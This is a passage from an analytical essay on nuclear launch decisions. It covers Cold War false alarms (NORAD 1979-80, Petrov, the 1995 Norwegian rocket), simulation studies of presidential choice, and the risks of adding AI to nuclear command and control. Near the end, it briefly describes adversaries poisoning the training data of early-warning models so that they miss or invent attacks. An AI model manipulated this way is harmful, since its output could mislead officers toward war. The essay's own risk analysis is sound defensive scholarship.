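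Launch under attack had become "virtually automatic". Carter had made it an official presidential option, but the staff who wrote the war plan considered it a purely military matter in which civilians should not interfere. According to the archive, the president did not have a true option until later in the 1980s. This evidence is about how planners treated the decision and does not show that crews could have launched without an order. But a president has a harder time withholding an order that everyone expects.

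Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official who worked on the war plan, said that the withholds would not have spared Soviet cities, because the planning staff had defined "city" in such a way that all of them would have been destroyed anyway. The supposedly limited attacks were also so large that Soviet leaders could not have told them from an all-out strike. Reagan could have responded immediately to a small Soviet nuclear attack only with the Major Attack Options. Smaller options became available in the late 1980s, after Caspar Weinberger insisted on them.

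These criticisms come from Miller, Blair and Peter Feaver, not from the outline. Feaver argued that secrecy around targeting hid serious departures from national policy. The three critics' different vantage points make the general picture credible, though outsiders cannot check it against the war plan.

Reagan's predecessors had also struggled to get the choices they wanted. *A Sobering Duty* (2025), a Center for Strategic and International Studies report by Kos and Gibbons on every administration from Harry Truman's to Biden's, finds that presidents were generally horrified by the plans for total nuclear war. Several asked for a wider range of smaller options, but entrenched interests and bureaucratic procedures got in the way. A president in a crisis has no time to discover that an option differs from its description.

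### Experiments on choosing under pressure

Nobody has observed a president deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality simulation of the decision, called the Nuclear Biscuit after the president's code card. Princeton's programme on science and global security (SGS), a partner in the project, reports that they collected data between September and December 2021, recruiting Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They carried out one experiment and two controlled observations, and interviewed participants afterwards. They deposited the transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a research archive (Weiner and Kütt 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*).

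The journalist Julian Borger tried the simulation and described it in the Guardian article *'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021). The participant is in the Oval Office when a siren sounds, and an officer leads them to an underground command room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, and officers have high confidence that they are heading for the United States, probably for the missile silos. About 2 million Americans are expected to die. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and a Secret Service officer talks about evacuation while someone else explains the attack. A general warns that the whole silo force will be lost if the clock reaches zero.

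The military aide then lays out three options. The first is a "limited" strike on Russian silos and major submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 million to 15 million people. The second is a larger strike on Russia's nuclear forces, which would kill 10 million to 25 million. The third adds Russia's leaders and war industries to the targets and would kill 30 million to 45 million. Borger had 12 minutes and 44 seconds left when the general told him to watch the clock. Most estimates would give a real president less time.

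Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three strikes and that "only very few decided not to respond". In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles puts the share lower, saying that two-thirds chose to launch, even when advisers warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. The accounts may cover different groups, since Kütt spoke while the trials were still under way.

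Weiner said participants wanted more information but felt they had to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to end the experience. She also told Riles that people fell back on the language and habits of nuclear planning and tried to protect military assets before human lives. Borger rejected all three strikes. He ordered an attack on Russia's remaining arsenal only after the first warheads had landed and confirmed the warning was real. On advice, he delegated launch authority to the vice president in case he was dead by then. He described the pressure to take one of the Pentagon's options as almost overwhelming.

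According to Princeton SGS's notice for a seminar by Weiner and Kütt, the results cast doubt on whether any president would behave as rationally as US nuclear policy assumes. That is a lot to infer from students and policy professionals who knew that nobody would die. Global Zero, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, helped fund and design the project, and the designers chose how hard the general would push. But stand-ins for the president have complained of similar pressure in the Pentagon's own exercises.

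Practice might help a president do better, but few presidents seem to have had much. The researchers told Borger that they had found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. Reagan may be another exception. According to the National Security Archive's chronology, he attended a run-through of a simulated missile-attack conference at the Pentagon command centre in November 1981, though the chronology does not show how demanding the session was.

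The way officers present the options may matter as much as the time available to decide. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is explicitly listed. When it is not, most choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Its reading list includes a manuscript on the subject by Weiner, Kütt, Slovic and two colleagues. If the finding holds, launch rates in the Nuclear Biscuit were high partly because every option offered was a strike.

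People are open to this kind of influence even when they can take their time. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Respondents could continue the war, with American troop losses ranging from 100 to 40,000 across most versions, or end it sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Some read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read 2 million. Later, everyone saw both bombs and the ground war side by side.

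People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as expected American losses rose. Saving the same number of lives also mattered less to people when more lives were at risk. A strike that cut troop deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 got less support than one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, although each saved 8,000. Some people who were appalled by a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians came to support it when the alternative would kill 2 million. The same kind of comparison could make the first option in the Nuclear Biscuit more appealing, because a strike that kills at least 5 million people looks moderate beside one that kills 30 million.

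The survey measured ordinary Americans' opinions on using nuclear weapons first, in a war that did not threaten their country's survival. It cannot show how a president would respond to incoming missiles. But the respondents were under no time pressure, which is a reason to doubt that more time alone would solve the problem.

Slovic and colleagues propose printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. The change would not shorten the president's decision time or remove any option, so even a supporter of launch on warning could accept it. Its value would depend on whether a president who chose to pause could get an order out after the first explosions.

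## False warnings of attack and how they were caught

Officers dismissed the Cold War's false alarms, mainly in emergency conferences, before they reached an American president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, described three levels of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts worked out what a sensor had detected. If the head of NORAD thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and began taking steps to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

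The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other heat sources that looked like rockets. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences about harmless detections and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have been threats to North America. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

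Two of the four false warnings began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at 4 a.m. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described the "very chilling experience" of hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in its system while he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered a more urgent call that would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

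The following March, Soviet forces fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the threat assessment call ended after five minutes, when the missiles came down in Kamchatka. By then the president's airborne command post had begun to roll.

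The other two alarms started in NORAD's own computers.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD's command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Technicians were testing software for a new computer system, the 427M, and according to the U.S. Space Force they had meant to use an off-line backup. The live system automatically sent the test data to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

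Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, wrote Carter an explanation of the false alarm, and Odom passed it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The officers could compare these sources because the satellites and one type of radar also sent data to their posts without going through NORAD. The Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

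Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives a more alarming account, in which missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but his memo was top secret and Carter could easily have checked what it said. Bomber crews started their engines in two false alarms the next year, so later writers may have merged the incidents.

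Sources also conflict about what NORAD concluded. A 2020 summary by the National Security Archive states that eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes but says NORAD concluded that no strategic attack was under way. The second version is almost certainly right, because Brown's memo and the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram for briefing NATO allies, both say the commands agreed within six minutes that the data were false. The Archive's summary may have left out the word "no".

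The cause of the false alarm at NORAD is less certain than most retellings suggest. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it. UPI (2019) nevertheless repeated the story that a lieutenant colonel had put a war-games tape into the wrong machine. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests such as war games, but the request failed for lack of money.

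The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reports that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary especially worried him. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed. In a memo from the State Department (1979), he suggested that Americans would also worry if they learned of a similar Soviet alarm. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

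### The faulty circuit of 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In late May 1980 a communications computer at NORAD began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false numbers, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

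The first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Its officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, in less than two minutes they ordered bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines, because any bomber still on the runway when a missile arrived would be lost.

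Brown described the rest of the sequence to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Six minutes after the first false display, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's began to show 200. The Pentagon duty officer convened a display conference and then a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts believed by then that the data were wrong, and the officer wanted the second conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under standing procedures, a threat assessment conference also started preparations at Pacific Command, whose airborne command post took off after the head of NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber alert ended a minute later.

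To find the fault, NORAD returned its computers to the same configuration. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and new software meant to catch it did not work. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly reported no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists a threat assessment conference that day. Odom's White House memo from the time, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says the alarm stayed below that level, which agrees with the senators' count.

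The officers could reject the warnings because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in ways that no real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving warnings of different attacks. NORAD then removed missile counts from the line-check message and installed a display of its outgoing data. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that in most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

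Investigators blamed a 46-cent integrated circuit. But in July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Brzezinski's night call

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes the best-known story about these alarms, from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

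The Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dated it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at the right time of night, lasted long enough for three calls, and showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles on the screens in Nebraska. The November alarm was over within minutes, and officials told reporters at the time that it had not been urgent enough to notify top officials.

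But a document the Archive published in 2020 also casts doubt on the June date. Odom wrote about the conference of 3 June, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". He addressed most of his notes on false alarms to Brzezinski. If this note was also for Brzezinski, it would be odd for Odom to tell him this after waking him three times that night. Brown's detailed chronology of 3 June does not mention a call to Brzezinski either.

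Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and the story may combine several nights, including the night of Odom's own 4 a.m. call in October 1979. It is therefore poor evidence that a false alarm came within a minute of reaching the president. The duty officers' records are better evidence, and in them the alarms stopped at a lower level.

### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow. By his account, he decided within about five minutes that the warning was false. He had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars never confirmed the launches. Investigators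 later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket plumes.

Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats Petrov's claim that he broke protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. But in 1999 he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that the reports came so fast that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and that his part was to tell his superiors it was false. There is no public evidence that Soviet nuclear forces went on alert. According to UPI, Petrov said he was later reprimanded and reassigned.

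People who think the world came close to war point to the timing. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret American review later concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year. A less sceptical officer could have reported the attack as confirmed to a frightened leadership, which would have had perhaps 20 minutes left to respond.

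Russia's mission to the United Nations rejected this view in 2006, when a group in New York honoured Petrov. It said that neither superpower would have considered using nuclear weapons on the warning of a single system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm it. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, has also doubted that a satellite warning alone could have led to a launch.

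The Russian mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Americans also looked for confirmation from two kinds of sensor. If Petrov had misjudged the warning, a Soviet launch would still have required several more mistakes. He was one of the first barriers to a launch, though the claim that he saved the world implies he was the last. His judgement still mattered, because no rule could stop a leader from acting before the radar data arrived. Petrov said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned mainly to obey orders. Part of the protection came from who happened to be on duty, as it had with Arkhipov aboard B-59.

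### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

The false warning in 1995 came from a working radar that had detected a real rocket. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the four-stage research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's coast, to study the northern lights. It was larger than their earlier rockets, and to a Russian radar crew near Murmansk it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crew.

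Petrov's main argument did not apply here, because a single missile could have been the start of an attack, meant to explode at high altitude and blind the Russian radars. The alarm went to the General Staff and then to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He consulted his defence minister while officers tracked the rocket. After several minutes they saw that it was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

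Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age. The alarm had reached Yeltsin, who could order a launch, and it would not have been raised if a letter had been forwarded. Sceptics reply that Russia was on fairly good terms with the West, that its forces are not known to have gone on alert, and that its officers had little reason to expect a surprise attack. Some also suspected that Yeltsin had exaggerated the episode to look decisive during an unpopular war in Chechnya.

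Most of what outsiders know about Yeltsin's part comes from Yeltsin himself, so they cannot tell how seriously he considered retaliation. The sceptics are probably right that he was far from ordering it. But their best argument depends on the politics of 1995, and the same rocket and lost letter would have been much more dangerous in 1983.

### Hawaii and India: errors outside the warning system

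At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an unannounced exercise for a real attack. The exercise recording contained the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". US military sensors detected no missile, and the state's alert system could not send warnings to the nuclear command chain. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had no message prepared for a false alarm.

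On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India admitted the accident two days later, blamed a malfunction during routine maintenance, and in August dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

Pakistani officers tracked a real missile, so comparing sensors could not have shown them that the launch was a mistake. They had to judge India's intentions. They had time to wait for an explanation because there was only one missile and it did little damage, but India did not use the military hotline to give them one.

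### What an alarm means in a calm week and in a crisis

How much an alarm should worry an officer depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Let *a* be the chance of an attack in a given interval, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if there is no attack. If a real attack always sets off an alarm, the probability that an alarm means an attack is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*).

The table uses invented numbers.

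| | Chance of attack | Chance of false alarm | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, assuming false alarms are as rare as before | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Crisis, with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

In a calm period, the officer should expect the alarm to be false, as Petrov did. In a crisis, an officer who assumes that the equipment is as reliable as usual would conclude that the same alarm is 99% likely to be real. That is roughly enough to justify a launch even for a president who thinks a mistaken launch is a hundred times as bad as waiting through a real attack. If the crisis has also made false alarms more common, the true probability is only 50%, far too low for that president to justify a launch.

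A crisis can make false warnings more likely. Staff switch on extra sensors, move crews to unfamiliar jobs and test equipment in a hurry, while the other side moves its own forces. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, describes an example from the Cuban missile crisis in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The air force had hastily turned a radar in New Jersey to watch for missiles from Cuba. On 28 October 1962 its operators reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. They had been running a tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded.

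A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it would wrongly confirm one false alarm in a hundred. Its confirmation then raises the probability that an alarm is real from 9% to 91% in the calm period, and from 50% to 99% in the crisis with more false alarms. But if both reports come from the same fault, the second adds nothing. In November 1979, several command posts displayed the same false attack because they were all receiving NORAD's test data. Only the direct sensor feeds provided a separate check.

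### Built-in accidents or working safeguards

Sagan draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some technologies are bound to produce what he called "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers do not foresee. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that one step quickly triggers the next, operators have little time to intervene. Adding safeguards may not prevent these accidents, because each safeguard is another part that can fail.

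The June 1980 alarms fit this theory well. The faulty circuit caused false alarms through a message meant to make the system more reliable by checking the lines. A conference meant to calm everyone led to an aircraft taking off, and the search for the fault set off another alarm.

Sagan also doubts that military organisations learn enough from such failures. He argues that by blaming a cheap chip or the wrong tape, officials avoided asking whether they had designed parts of the command system badly. Events in the months after November 1979 support him. Brown had assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases, on 5 and 6 March 1980, in which test data entered the system as real. In the first, a computer treated a simulated target as real. In the second,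 an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position.

The same two cases also support defenders of the system, who argue that people and separate sources of data catch its failures in time. Staff had warned everyone involved in the 6 March test three days ahead, they recognised the error at once, and no forces reacted. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, because senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before an attack. A commentary in Warrior Maven makes a similar case against William Perry, who treats the alarms as serious near misses.

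There is also some evidence that the United States learned from these errors. GAO considered the failures of November and June preventable and reported that NORAD had built a separate test site and improved its error checks. Bruce Blair found that the warning system kept failing after 1980, but without setting off alert measures. However, GAO also wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". GAO and the senators could both be right, because Moscow could have reacted dangerously to an American alert even if no American was close to ordering a launch. When reporters asked whether the two sides' alerts might feed each other, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

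The two sides disagree mainly about whether several things could go wrong together. In every American case, at least one independent source of data was working and contradicted the alarm. Sagan asks what would have happened if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, so that the satellites showed real launches, or if the alarm had come during a confrontation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* likewise argues that errors may eventually occur in a combination or at a time that makes people believe them. Defenders can answer that each added coincidence makes the sequence less likely. That is true of unrelated faults, but a crisis makes exercises, alerts, equipment errors and fear more common at once.

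It is impossible to tell from the record alone how likely a disastrous mistake was. Officers handled 147 possible threats in eighteen months without a disaster. Even with a 2% chance of a disastrous mistake each time, they would have had about a 5% chance of avoiding one throughout. For the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference, the same would be true with a failure rate as high as 53%. The real rates were surely far lower, but the reason to think so is how the system worked, including the need for a president's order, rather than the number of alarms handled safely. None of the 147 happened during a direct military confrontation between the superpowers, when the checks would matter most.

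In these cases, officers recognised the false alarms because they could check data that had not passed through the faulty part, had a few minutes to do so, and were willing to doubt the screen. Too much doubt would also be dangerous. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that came just after a burst of false data. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Requiring Strategic Air Command to check the sensor feeds before alerting its bombers reduced the risk of a needless alert, but it used time that the crews would need to escape a real attack.

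Just after the alarm of 6 June, Odom wrote *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, which called for an outside inquiry and for a command system that could survive a large attack. He wanted the president to depend less on the warning and to be able to respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the Carter administration's papers on national security, the false alarms made the administration more anxious to improve its command system. Carter signed PD-58, his directive on continuity of government, on 30 June 1980.

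## What AI could do at each step of the chain, and the errors it could add

Officers identified the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing data that had reached them by separate routes. AI could make such comparisons faster and more thorough, but it could also combine the data before officers see it, leaving them no separate sources to compare.

Computers have helped to run the American chain since the 1950s, when an air defence network called SAGE used them to process radar data. Missile warning software still relies on rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Planners have preferred software that people can predict and check. A machine learning model instead learns patterns from examples, which helps it with messy data, but its designers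 cannot list in advance the mistakes it will make. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can also summarise reports and propose plans.

In 2025 US Strategic Command told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for all critical actions. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review had not directly mentioned AI. Most details of the work since then are secret. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) acknowledge piecing together parts of *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* from open sources. The table, which also draws on Hays's study for the Federation of American Scientists, *On the Precipice* (2026), separates documented uses from inferred ones.

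| Step | What AI would do | Public evidence of American use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Tell a missile's heat or radar echo from the background | Documented for rule-based software; the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for picking out missiles in cluttered surroundings |
| Combining sensor data | Turn detections from many sensors into one picture | Documented: NORAD's Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors |
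| Judging intent | Search intelligence for signs that an attack is coming | Documented for conventional intelligence, inferred for nuclear warning |
| Drafting options | Propose strikes, estimate their effects and update them | Documented for older planning software, inferred for newer AI |
| Briefing the leader | Summarise the threat and the choices | Inferred |
| Routing messages | Detect jamming or damage and find another path for an order | Documented as military research, inferred for nuclear links |
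| Finding and briefing a successor | Track officials, apply the order of succession and prepare a briefing | No confirmed use; inferred from the task itself |

Some of these inferences are weak. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the newest AI is already entering the nuclear command chain, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the command chain, so testing a chatbot there is little evidence of how officers handle a missile warning. They also expect AI in a new naval data link, though its manufacturer does not mention AI.

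The evidence is firmer for the military's conventional networks. Hays describes Pentagon projects that use AI to combine data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The air force's part of this work has not formally entered nuclear operations. But many American command systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so AI bought for a conventional purpose could influence a nuclear decision without anyone having decided that it should.

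### From detection to judgement

At the sensor, a model could learn to recognise the causes of earlier false alarms, such as the sunlit clouds that Petrov's satellites reported as launches, or the falling rocket body that an Oregon radar misidentified as a missile. Hays mentions solar reflections and space debris as false positives that AI might help to remove. But the same filter could remove a real attack, because a new type of missile might look more like glare than like the launches in the training data. Officers would not see the discarded detection, so they could not question it.

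The next task is to combine the detections with one another and with other information. Software that checked every track against announced launches could have shown the Russian radar crew of 1995 the notice about the Norwegian rocket. Pathfinder was a response to a related problem. According to Mishra and Reiner, NORAD used to keep its data in separate systems, so nobody saw the whole picture. But keeping systems separate also prevents an error in one from spreading to the others.

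Judging intent is harder, because no sensor measures it. AI could search satellite images, intercepted messages and news reports for signs that missile units were leaving their bases or that leaders were taking shelter. That might have helped in the 1982 exercise, when the stand-in president received masses of facts but no assessment of what they meant. But a state that fears an attack also disperses its forces and shelters its leaders, so the same signs can mean fear or aggression. Hays warns that predictive tools might suggest a first strike that political leaders have not yet had time to consider.

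### From options to orders

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to generate and re-rank strike options continuously as intelligence arrives. It could also check whether an option's effects would match its label, which would have exposed the "withholds" of 1982 that did not really spare Soviet cities. But planners and lawyers, who review the black book in advance, could not give the same scrutiny to a strike that software had proposed two minutes earlier. A program that ranks strikes might also omit the option to wait, and people in experiments were more likely to launch when that option was not listed.

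A language model could brief the leader in plain terms and answer questions, which would have helped Richard Schweiker, the health secretary who struggled with the war-plan briefing in 1982. It could also leave out the most important words, so that "One satellite shows a possible launch, and the radars cannot detect it yet" might become "Russia has launched". A hurried president probably wouldn't ask for the original report.

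Orders must then reach the forces. Hays thinks AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than people. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked on software that defends networks in this way. Rerouting might have kept the president's calls from dropping on 11 September 2001, but it would not have helped the air defence staff who received the shoot-down order and were unsure how pilots should act on it.

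Hays also suggests that AI could look for unusual messages as an extra check on authentication. This check could fail badly after a decapitating attack. The first order from a secretary of agriculture who has just become president, sent from a shelter over a backup link, would be unusual in almost every respect. The always/never dilemma arises again here, because software that blocked the order would stop a lawful command, while software that accepted unusual orders too readily would help an impostor.

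To help with succession, a program could track everyone in line, apply the 1947 act and start briefing the likely successor while officers were still making calls. In March 1981 it could have immediately shown the Situation Room that the Speaker came before Alexander Haig in the line of succession. A faster search could matter a great deal, since a five-minute delay would take up more than half the time available to decide. But the program would depend on reports of who had died, which would be least reliable after an attack on Washington. It might also give a definite answer to a question that the law leaves open, such as whether a president's delegation of authority to the secretary of defense remains valid after the president dies.

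### Russia, China, Britain and France

Evidence from the other four states is much thinner. Saltini and colleagues note that China has a simpler command system than the United States and less Cold War equipment to replace, which makes new technology easier to install. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, used military articles, patents and procurement records to study the Chinese military's interest in generative AI for intelligence work. It cautions that these sources do not necessarily represent official policy. The sources also concern intelligence in general, so any claim that a Chinese model judges nuclear warnings is an inference.

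Russia's Perimeter system shows that Moscow has been willing to automate part of the launch process, but its publicly known features date from the 1980s and are not evidence that it uses machine learning.

There seems to be no confirmed public account of Britain or France using AI in nuclear warning or advice. American software could still affect Britain, which hosts one of the radars in the US warning network. In November 1979, NORAD's test data reached a British command centre. If an American model produced a false picture of an attack today, officials in London might see it too.

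China, Britain, France and the United States have all said that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not rule out using AI at any earlier step.

### Why good test results may not carry over

Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so a model meant to recognise one has to learn from test launches, exercises and simulations. Its developers can measure how often it raises a false alarm on ordinary days, for which they have years of data, but they cannot measure how well it would perform in a real attack.

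Even testing a model on false alarms would take a long time. To be 95% confident that it wrongly confirms fewer than 1% of them, testers would need it to judge about 300 in a row correctly, because a model with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). American command posts assessed 147 possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980. At that rate, the test would take about three years, and if those years were peaceful, it would provide no evidence of how the model would perform in a superpower confrontation.

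Training on simulations also creates a risk. A model that had learned to recognize attacks from simulations might have classified the test data of November 1979 as a real attack with high confidence. It could have rejected the data, as the officers did, only if its designers had given it the satellite and radar feeds and trained it to weigh them.

War would also change the data, because crews would move radars, aircraft would fly unusual routes, and some sensors would be damaged or jammed. Mishra and Reiner explain that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, cannot apply what it has learned to another and often needs retraining when its surroundings change. Today's general models adapt far better and would probably cope with some surprises, but testers have no real attacks to test them on either.

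An enemy might deliberately mislead an early-warning model. Hays warns that adversaries could poison training data, by adding doctored examples that teach a model to make mistakes, or manipulate the data that allies share. A state planning a first strike would want the model to miss its missiles. A third party trying to start a war between two others would want it to report missiles that did not exist. People can be fooled too, but an attacker with a stolen copy of the model could test tricks on it in private until one worked. Officers who suspected tampering might also ignore a correct warning.

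Language models add errors that are hard to notice. The faulty circuit of June 1980 was easier to spot because it produced erratic missile counts, whereas a false sentence in a summary reads like the true sentences around it. Defense One (2026) reports that a study from the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the output is wrong. This form of automation bias would make a well-written mistake more dangerous than a garbled one.

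### The false report about a Chinese ship

A mistake of this kind nearly led to an armed boarding in 2026. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) first reported the episode, citing four people familiar with it.

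According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other.

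The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's error and called off the boarding.

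The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", which may be too strong, since a boarding could have ended in a diplomatic protest. People can also make this mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none.

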